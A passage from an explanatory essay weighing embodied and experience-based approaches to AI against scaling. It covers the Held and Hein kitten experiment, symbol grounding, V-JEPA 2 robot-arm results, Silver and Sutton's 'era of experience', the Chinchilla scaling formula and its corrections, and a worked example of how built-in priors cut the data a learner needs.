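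Robots of this kind show how a body can help with movement. The claim that a body also matters for mental development comes largely from psychology, and the most famous evidence for it is an experiment with kittens. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised most of their ten pairs of kittens in darkness until they were strong enough to use a small carousel, then put each pair in it for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements turned the carousel and carried the other kitten in a basket on the opposite side. A striped wall surrounded them, so both saw roughly the same moving patterns, but only the walking kitten's own steps caused the motion it saw.

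The active kittens, unlike the passive ones, learned to blink at approaching objects, to stretch out their paws before reaching a surface, and to avoid an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. Paolo and colleagues argue that this shows physical interaction is vital in shaping cognitive abilities.

The passive kittens could follow a moving object with their eyes, and their pupils responded normally to light, but they could not guide their movements by sight. They acquired that ability within about two days of walking freely in a lit room. Inattention may also have contributed to their problem, because an animal that controls nothing has less reason to watch. So the experiment is good evidence only that kittens need to link movement with vision in order to coordinate the two. It did not test reasoning, or whether a machine could learn the same link from recordings of someone else's movements.

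Linda Smith and Michael Gasser made a broader argument from child development in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005). They drew six lessons from babies: an intelligent system should use several senses, develop in stages, have a physical body, live among other people, explore, and learn a language. Several senses help a baby learn because each provides a check on the others, without anyone labelling the experience. A baby who shakes a rattle, for example, sees, feels and hears it at the same moment. Exploration helps because a baby who starts without a goal can discover one. When researchers tie a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a hanging mobile, the baby soon discovers that kicking moves the mobile, and kicks more.

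These are plausible accounts of how babies learn, but they leave open whether a machine has to learn the same way. A history of embodied AI in Communications of the ACM describes research in which generative neural networks learned many physical concepts in a different order from children. Children's path to those concepts is evidently not the only one, although the networks may have learned shallower versions of them. Smith and Gasser also include learning a language among their lessons, and they think it changes what a child can think about.

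### From robots to general intelligence

Paolo and colleagues, at Huawei's research laboratories, apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought. Their main criticism of language models is that they do not care about truth. A network that learns from a fixed collection of text has no stake in whether its answers are correct and cannot look for information that would be valuable to it. The researchers see this as the reason language models invent facts and part of the reason they are hard to align with human values. They argue that an agent that has to sustain itself in the world would learn the value of being right.

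An embodied agent would need perception, action, memory and learning. Its actions would include both fast reflexes and planned behaviour, and planning would need a world model, a requirement at odds with Brooks's approach. Learning is the hardest part. Neural networks that train on new experience tend to lose what they learned earlier, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Standard learning theory also fits poorly because it assumes a fixed training distribution, while a robot's own actions determine what data it collects. A robot that avoids stairs, for example, will learn little about them, and the theory offers little guidance on how to detect or correct that gap.

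Paolo and colleagues also expect a body to save much of the work of assembling data. Developers now have to match images with sounds and text, whereas a robot with several sensors receives matched data automatically because the events happen together. But they want most training to take place in simulators, which engineers would have to build, so the labour moves from collecting data to building simulators and may not shrink. They acknowledge that robots that do well in simulation can fail in reality, and that nobody has solved this problem. They also accept that training on internet data could give an agent a useful start before it begins to act. Their proposal therefore includes large models, and they dispute only that larger ones will be enough.

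Karim Nouira, whose team develops AI for robots, has a more radical view. According to Hyperight's *Why Embodied Intelligence and Navigation Matter More Than LLM Scale*, he believes that intelligence is the ability to navigate, meaning to get from one state to another under constraints, as a rat does in a maze or a mathematician does in going from assumptions to a proof. In his view, language came late in evolution, as a way of compressing what animals had already learned by moving about. The article was prepared with AI tools from a podcast interview, so the wording may not be his.

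Nouira's test is picking up objects in a warehouse, which may hold tens of thousands of products in untidy piles, with new ones arriving all the time. The robot has to recognise an unfamiliar object, predict how it will move and adjust its grip. He expects that once a system can do this reliably, assembly and eventually abstract planning will follow from the same abilities. The article also makes the stronger claim that a system that cannot do this will not learn abstract reasoning from more data.

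The word "navigation" is ambiguous in this definition. If it covers any search for a route from one state to another, a chess program navigates, and the definition gives no reason to build a body. If it means movement through physical space, the stronger claim looks false. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad without first learning to handle objects in a warehouse. Nouira could reply that such reasoning is brittle, which is worth testing, but a system can evidently acquire a good deal of it before any physical training.

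### Whether meaning needs a body

One philosophical argument is that text alone can never be enough, however well a system performs. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary. Looking up each word would lead only to more Chinese words. Harnad argued that for symbols to mean anything, some of them have to connect to things in the world without going through other symbols.

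He proposed that the connection comes from the senses. A child learns to recognise horses and stripes by seeing examples, and attaches a word to each category. If someone then tells the child that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the child can recognise a zebra at first sight, because the new word is defined by words that are already grounded. A basic stock of grounded words can therefore support a great many others. This supports the case for some contact with the world but weakens the case for a body. Brooks went further, holding that symbols had no meaning for an agent unless it was continually perceiving the world and taking part in it.

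Researchers can measure part of what a system misses if it learns only from words, which Harnad's argument does not quantify. *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared how people and language models rate 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or how much they use a part of the body, such as the hand or foot, to interact with it.

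The models matched people most closely on the non-sensory features, less on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones, as one would expect if text captures opinions and emotions well but movement badly. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual features. These models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways, but the closer match on visual features in particular suggests that the images caused it.

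For the embodied camp, this is a mixed result. Language alone left a gap, which was widest where the body matters most. But the improvement on visual features came from pictures the models had not collected themselves, so sensory data helped without any action. The study did not test a model that had learned by moving, so whether a body would close the motor gap is unknown. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. Agreement on ratings is an indirect measure of meaning, because a system could accurately rate how much people use their feet to kick a ball without being able to kick one.

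Defenders of language models also reply that text already carries much of what bodies have learned. Kirsh gives the reasoning, although he was writing about people. Language lets someone draw attention to a precise fact, such as the bluntness of a particular pin, that would be very hard to convey by pointing. It also lets each generation store what it has found out and pass it on far faster than genes could. A model trained on this record learns what people found out by lifting heavy pans and walking on wet floors, though it has done neither. In Harnad's zebra example, a model could likewise learn from a description, provided it already had some grounded words.

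The written record is least complete where people have never needed to write things down. Kirsh points out that to pick up an unfamiliar object, a person has to judge where its weight lies, where to grip it and how slippery it is. A table listing the right grasp for every combination of shape, weight and texture would be enormous. Instructions for carrying a full cup leave out the force of each finger because the reader's hand adjusts it automatically. A robot lacks this ability, so it needs data on movement as well as text, or an engineer who can work out the forces from mechanics.

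## The case for learning from observation and action instead of text

Some researchers want to keep large neural networks but get this missing data from video and machines' own actions. The best known is Yann LeCun, who left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling today's language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He wants AI to learn a world model, mostly by watching. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who specialise in reinforcement learning, put more weight on trial and error. Transformer treats these as separate bets, since a system can learn to predict events without acting, or learn by trial and error without a world model.

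### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. A model that has to predict every pixel must predict how each leaf will move, which it cannot do and which rarely matters. A JEPA instead predicts a summary of the scene, which can omit the movement of the leaves.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version that Meta trained on video. Training works like this:

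1. **Hide.** A program cuts a clip into small patches and removes some of them.
2. **Encode.** A network called the encoder turns the remaining patches into lists of numbers, known as representations.
3. **Predict.** Another network, the predictor, receives these representations and the positions of the missing patches. It predicts the representations of the missing patches.
4. **Compare.** A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to supply the correct answers, and training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

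If x is the clip with patches missing, y the complete clip and Δ the positions of the gaps, the error is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the second copy of the encoder. The bars mean the sum of absolute differences over only the missing patches.

This error has an obvious loophole. Suppose the hidden part of a video contains just two numbers. One is the ball's position, which the visible part determines. The other is 1 if a leaf is up and 0 if it is down, which are equally likely.

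| What the model has to predict | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|
| Both numbers | 0.5 |
| A representation that keeps only the ball's position | 0 |
| A representation that is always zero | 0 |

The always-zero representation is perfectly predictable but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues set the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's instead of training them directly, so training cannot simply change the answers to match the predictions. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a constant representation would still have zero error. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses collapse more directly by adding a penalty unless the representations of different examples spread out in a bell curve in every direction, which a constant representation cannot do.

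### From internet video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. A model cannot learn from video alone what a motor command will do, so they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The predictor received the camera image, the position of the arm and gripper, and the change in position from one frame to the next, which served as the action. It received no rewards, and nothing indicated what the operator was trying to do or whether the attempt succeeded.

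The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how an action will change the representation of the scene. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The program samples sequences of actions at random, predicts the outcome of each, and measures how far that outcome is from the representation of the photograph. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them, and repeats this several times. The arm then carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes another picture, and starts again.

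The team tested the model in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. The surroundings and objects were unfamiliar, but the arms were the same type as in the training recordings. The team compared the model with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid. Each figure below combines ten attempts in each laboratory.

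| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With only twenty attempts, a score of 65% is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%. Even so, the differences on the cup tasks are too large to be explained by chance. The results also bear on a question the kitten experiment left open, because this model learned to link movement with vision from recordings of movements that people had chosen.

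Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes this as a speed advantage of about 15 times, but V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many candidate actions, which made it about 150 times faster per candidate. However, Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, several times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC, and the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of predicting representations.

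V-JEPA 2-AC needed a good deal of human help. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer from the image which way the arm would move. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two photographs as intermediate goals, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the program switched between goals on a fixed schedule. Planning how to move one cup took nearly 5 minutes, at 16 seconds for each of 18 steps.

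Longer plans are harder because each prediction builds on the last. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best one, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible plans to search grows much faster, as it does for active-inference planners, because each added step multiplies it.

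### What followed V-JEPA 2

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to *AMI Labs*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The company has disclosed no product plans or timetable. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still researching and building, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, an Arabic news article in Okaz.

Rabbat, LeCun and others developed H-JEPA to handle long plans. It stacks several world models, each predicting further ahead and in a more abstract representation than the one below. The top model plans towards the final goal, and its predictions become goals for the model below, much as a person crossing a city chooses a route before thinking about individual steps.

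Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A single-level planner reached the goal in 18% of attempts, while a three-level planner reached it in 73% and used less computation to plan. The top level tracked the robot's location in the maze but lost the details of its leg positions, which change too quickly to predict far ahead. When all the levels shared one representation, the success rate was a little over half as high, so both the abstraction and the division into stages helped.

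Adding a fourth level did not improve results in the maze. The three-level model did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. The researchers measured success at control only in simulation. For real robots, they compared the model's plans with recorded movements.

Two other projects reduce the amount of searching. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) adds networks that propose complete plans, so that an H-JEPA world model only has to pick the best. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model to both predict outcomes and suggest actions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, while planning 32 times faster.

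Meta has continued this work without LeCun. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. About 6,700 hours of robot activity had matching records of the robots' actions, roughly 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. The new models can control a real robot to pick up and place objects using a single photograph of the final result, without intermediate goals.

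### Learning from consequences

V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA learned from existing recordings, not from their own successes and failures. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that an agent's own experience will become the main source of progress in AI. They expect developers to use up most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science. Imitation also has a limit that more human data would not remove, because no archive contains the theorems or technologies that people have yet to discover.

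Silver and Sutton think an AI system has to form hypotheses, run experiments and change its mind, or it will repeat the errors in its training data. They give the example of a system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such explanations in the same way.

Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such an agent can keep producing useful data because it can attempt harder problems as it improves.

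Silver and Sutton want experience to replace much of what developers now take from people:

| Current practice | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| Examples that people have written | The results of the agent's own actions |
| Experts' opinions of an answer | Measured consequences |
| Short, separate conversations | Experience that continues for months or years |
| Reasoning that imitates human thought | Methods of reasoning that the agent discovers, including planning with a world model |

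An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call the eater's report a grounded reward. They argue that an agent that depends on experts' opinions cannot discover a strategy the experts underrate. In their scheme, if a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The user's later feedback would correct the network if it chose a poor reward.

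It is unclear how far the AlphaProof example generalises. A proof checker can check a proof reliably, quickly and cheaply, whereas a drug trial can take years and a measure such as an exam result can improve without the student learning much. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world experience takes time and that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games but did not progress to open-ended problems. They believe that agents with more ways to act and more flexible rewards can now do so, but their essay includes no experiment that tests this outside areas such as mathematics.

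Silver and Sutton also wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". Transformer's 2026 article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Both claims can be true because many recent gains have come from rewarding models in post-training, which is partly what Silver and Sutton recommend. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

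### Whether this is still scaling

A sceptic could say that learning from observation and action is still data-driven scaling, only with different data, and V-JEPA 2 supports that view. Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, which raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1 point. A larger encoder added 1.5 points and longer training added 0.8. Higher resolution and longer clips brought the total gain to 4 points.

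RoboJEPA supports it more strongly. Zholus and colleagues found that the model's prediction error L falls predictably as the amount of computation C used in training increases:

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

E is the error that would remain no matter how much computation they used, and they estimated A, α and γ from their results. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

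The contrast with language models has also weakened. Developers now train these models on images and video as well as text. Silver and Sutton point out that coding models learn from running their code and seeing the results, and that newer agents operate computers through the same screens as people. If experience is what matters, the companies that make language models can collect it too.

Transformer quotes LeCun as saying that human-level AI will not come "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), which leaves room for scaling something else. His side can argue that what a network has to predict matters as well as how much data it receives. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study of video models' internal representations, which found that training the models to predict rather than reconstruct made the representations useful for choosing actions. H-JEPA's improvement in the maze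 came from a change in structure, and it needed less computation for planning.

V-JEPA 2-AC did save robot data, but the saving is easy to overstate. It could learn from 62 hours of robot recordings because its encoder had already learned from more than a million hours of video. Meta then used far more robot data for RoboJEPA. A fairer test of LeCun's idea would compare a JEPA with a video generator of the same size, trained on the same data and used to control the same robot.

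Developers can also combine the two approaches. PAN 2, a world model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns the prediction back into video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), this lets people compare its predictions with what really happens. That is harder with a JEPA because its predictions are lists of numbers, and someone would have to train a separate program to turn them into pictures.

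Silver and Sutton have less reason to resist the objection. The Decoder notes that Sutton is known for arguing that general methods that use more computation eventually beat those that rely on human insight. Silver and Sutton count it as a strength that earlier game-playing agents could improve with larger networks, more experience and more thinking time. They disagree with making human data the main thing to scale.

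## The case for scaling

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research, Sutton explained why general methods that use more computation tend to perform best. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge of the problem would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

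Sutton gave four main examples:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep search, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge that reduced the need for search | Search, combined with learning from games the program played against itself |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
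| Vision | Searches for edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep neural networks |

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, then stops helping and even holds back progress. Because the world is endlessly complex, he wrote, designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity, not simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

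Two of the four examples are board games, whose exact rules let a program practise without limit, an advantage robots lack. Sutton was also mainly criticising programs that imitate how people believe they think. His warning clearly applies to AXIOM's assumptions about objects, but less clearly to active inference, which its supporters present as a general method of learning and planning. By Sutton's standard, active inference should be judged by whether its agents keep improving as computation grows.

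### Whether language models follow the lesson

People often cite the essay in support of large language models. Sutton was more qualified when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with him in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

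Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this would not necessarily fail, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people become attached to that knowledge. AlphaProof is hard to reconcile with that claim, since it started with human proofs and then generated far more of its own. Sutton also said that the bitter lesson was an observation about one period of history and might not apply to the next 70 years.

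### A formula for the benefits of scale

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how much language models improve with scale. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

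- L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
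- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data.
- A and B set the size of those two terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Using ten times as much data multiplies the last term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52.

The formula also helps developers divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. It gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

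*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now train some small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Corrections to the formula

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had noticeably distorted the formula's predictions. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead researchers confirmed. This made the reported error ranges much too narrow; justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

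The new fit put β at 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| The same, with ten times the data | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.94 → 1.86 | 1.97 → 1.93 |

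Under the corrected fit, ten times as much data shrinks the data term to only 43% of its starting value. But the term starts at less than half its size in the original fit, so the total loss falls by less than the original fit predicted. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from another dataset and got a similar exponent, 0.353.

The 20-to-1 rule still held after these corrections. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods, but the corrected fit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) then found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 with each set of counts.

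Long-range forecasts are much less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's answer. When extended to 300 times the computation of the largest run, these curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in how much computation they predicted a model would need to reach a given loss. Some of this difference came from poor fitting, but in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. The formula is therefore good evidence that more data and larger models reduce the loss, but a poor guide to how much computation a distant target would require.

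### From lower loss to better performance

The loss is an average over text like the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues could estimate it from the training runs themselves because their models never completed a full pass through the dataset. In the first section's equation, their formula describes R(P), the average error over the training distribution, but not R(Q) − R(P), the additional error when conditions change.

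Evidence about abilities has to come from other tests, such as MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, Gopher 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, compared with 89.8% for human experts. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that more than a year earlier. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, so a better-trained model does not improve at everything.

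Scaled systems have since come much further. By 2026, Transformer described leading language models as able to carry out many, though not all, long and complicated tasks without human oversight. Larger pre-training runs account for only part of this progress.

### What broad training provides

Supporters of scaling can answer the call for built-in priors by arguing that a model learns its own from broad data. An agent that learns a task by trial and error, starting with random actions, might succeed only once in a million attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Pre-training might raise that rate to once in ten, which would let it start improving immediately. Patel made this case to Sutton, who rejected it. Sutton argued that prior knowledge has to be about something that can turn out to be true or false, whereas a language model has no goal and never finds out whether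 it said the right thing.

That is a reasonable criticism of pre-training on text alone. It is weaker against post-training, where a program can check a proof or run code. Sutton replied that mathematics differs from the physical world, where a system has to learn what its actions cause. Yet pre-training on internet video helped V-JEPA 2-AC learn to control a robot arm. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) also found that robot models learned from videos of people, though only after enough pre-training on robot data.

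Scaling also spreads the cost of training over many tasks. If a system costs $300 million to develop and people use it for 10,000 different tasks, the development cost is $30,000 per task. Building a separate program for each task could easily cost more. Developers can also copy a trained network, whereas each child has to learn everything from the beginning. Sutton himself told Patel that copying would be a huge saving.

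The saving is smaller if each new task requires a lot of extra engineering, as it often does in robotics. Each use of the model also adds a running cost, which rises with the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues counted Chinchilla's smaller size as an advantage for this reason.

### When built-in assumptions become a limit

The pendulum from the first section shows how an assumption that helps at first can become a limit later. Suppose a designer builds a network that cannot predict any change in energy, then uses it for a real pendulum that loses 1% of its energy with every swing. For the first few swings the assumption is nearly right, so the network needs little data. After 50 swings the pendulum has about 60% of its energy left, but the network still predicts 100%, and more data will not correct the error. A network without the assumption would do worse at first but could learn about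 friction.

A designer who noticed the problem could add friction to the model, or replace the strict rule with a penalty that strong evidence can override. So the argument is strongest against rigid assumptions that are slightly wrong. Sutton also argues that such repairs take time away from work on methods that use more computation.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies similar reasoning to training data in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. Real robot data is expensive, so developers look for substitutes such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers. Levine argues that these limit what a model can learn:

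1. Someone has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot, for example which movement of a gripper matches a movement of a human hand.
2. The model can use what it learns only where the substitute resembles reality closely enough for the lesson to carry over.
3. As models become more capable, they get better at telling the two apart, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over.
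4. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information that would have helped it.

Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real experience but cannot replace it. His argument therefore supports scaling with data from real robots, which is what his company works on, but not with just any cheap data. It also resembles Sutton's complaint that text records what people did, not what happens when the system acts.

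One of Levine's readers objected that real experience is obviously best, and the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players can develop most of their skill through drills before they face strong opponents. Another reader suggested that simulations might improve faster than models learn to distinguish them from reality. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that hand-held devices can collect more varied data than remote-controlled robots, which usually work at a few fixed stations. Simulators can produce very large datasets quickly, and engineers can reduce the mismatch with reality by randomly varying the conditions. These replies weaken the claim that substitutes for real data set a fixed limit, but they are compatible with Levine's advice to use some real data as well.

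### Diminishing returns and scarce data

Critics of scaling can use Hoffmann and colleagues' formula too. Cutting the data term to a tenth would take about 3,700 times as much data under the published exponent, or about 540 times under the corrected one. The model would still have the extra loss from its limited size. A supporter could reply that small reductions in loss may bring valuable new abilities, but the formula cannot be used to test this because it does not measure abilities.

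Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped demonstrate the power of scaling with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and saying that AI has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

Data may also run short before computation does. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. They expected larger datasets to help only if the data was high quality. Recordings of robots' motor commands are even scarcer than text.

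### The structure that remains

Even the most successful networks contain some human design. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision systems still use convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter to every part of an image. A filter that learns to detect an ear in one corner can then detect one anywhere. For a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image, a 3-by-3 filter needs 9 weights, while connecting every pixel to every point in an output of the same size would take 100 million.

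Language models rely on attention, which calculates how relevant each token is to the others and combines their information accordingly. Attention builds in weaker assumptions than convolution because it does not specify in advance which tokens matter to each other. All the models behind Hoffmann and colleagues' formula used attention, so the formula describes only how this one successful design improves with scale.

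Sutton went further in his interview with Patel, saying that the usual training algorithm finds a solution to the examples it is trained on, but that nothing in it favours solutions that work well on new ones. He believes that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting the design until it did. Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows exactly what was in those models' training data, so they are poor evidence about generalisation.

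If Sutton is right about this, human design has contributed more to scaling than his essay suggests. But convolution and attention, unlike the edge detectors they helped to replace, leave most of what the network detects to learning. Designers can therefore build in structure and still benefit from more data, provided the network can learn what they did not anticipate.

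## Whether built-in knowledge reduces the data needed

Learning theory can put a number on how much data a correct prior saves.

### What a correct assumption saves

Suppose a program has to learn which situations in a video game are harmful. The game has 20 types of object and 50 places where the player can touch one, which makes 1,000 situations. Each is either harmful or safe, so there are 2^1000 possible rules. A designer who knows that only the type of object matters can reduce these to 2^20, or about a million.

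If the true rule is among the candidates, and the program picks any candidate that fits every example so far, then it needs at most

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

examples. |H| is the number of candidate rules, e is the error rate the designer will accept, and d is the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. The formula comes from counting how many bad rules could survive. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction e of the time has a chance of at most (1 − e)^m of fitting m random examples, and this is no more than exp(−em). Multiplying by |H| gives an upper limit on the chance that any bad rule survives. Setting that limit equal to d gives m.

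With e and d both at 0.05, a learner needs about 13,900 examples to choose among 2^1000 candidates and about 337 to choose among 2^20. Each yes-or-no question that the designer answers correctly in advance saves about 14 examples.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a real learner may need far fewer examples. If all the situations were equally common, a program that only memorised results would see about 95% of the 1,000 situations after 3,000 examples, and about 95% of the 20 types after 58. The prior still cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 50.

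The saving depends on the true rule being among the candidates. If spikes are harmful only at the bottom of the screen, none of the 2^20 rules is correct and, as with the pendulum, more examples will not help. A softer prior avoids most of this risk. The designer can give half the probability to the rules that depend only on type, spread the other half over all 2^1000 rules, and have the program choose the most probable rule that fits the examples. The formula then replaces ln|H| with ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the true rule. This adds about 14 examples to either figure, so the program needs about 351 if only type matters and still about 13,900 otherwise.

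The calculation also assumes that examples are drawn at random, but a game player's own moves affect what it sees. The formula therefore shows why priors help, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular game will take to learn.

### Objects and causes

The best-known argument for building in this kind of knowledge is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. One of its examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. In a controlled test, a deep network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as people who had practised for two hours.

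Lake and his colleagues thought people learned faster because they already knew a great deal. People expect objects to persist and move continuously, and other agents to have goals. They explain events by their causes, build new ideas from old ones, and use what they learned in one task to learn the next. Someone who sees Frostbite for the first time can guess that the water is dangerous and the igloo is worth building.

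Lake and his colleagues argued that a machine needs such knowledge early on, but they left open whether it had to be innate. A network that learned the same expectations from experience would also meet the requirement. AXIOM, whose designers cite their work, tests the version of the argument in which people supply the knowledge.

### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM is an active-inference agent that sees only the pixels on the screen. One of its games is Explode, in which a bomber drops bombs and the player moves a bucket to catch them. AXIOM builds its model of a game in four parts:

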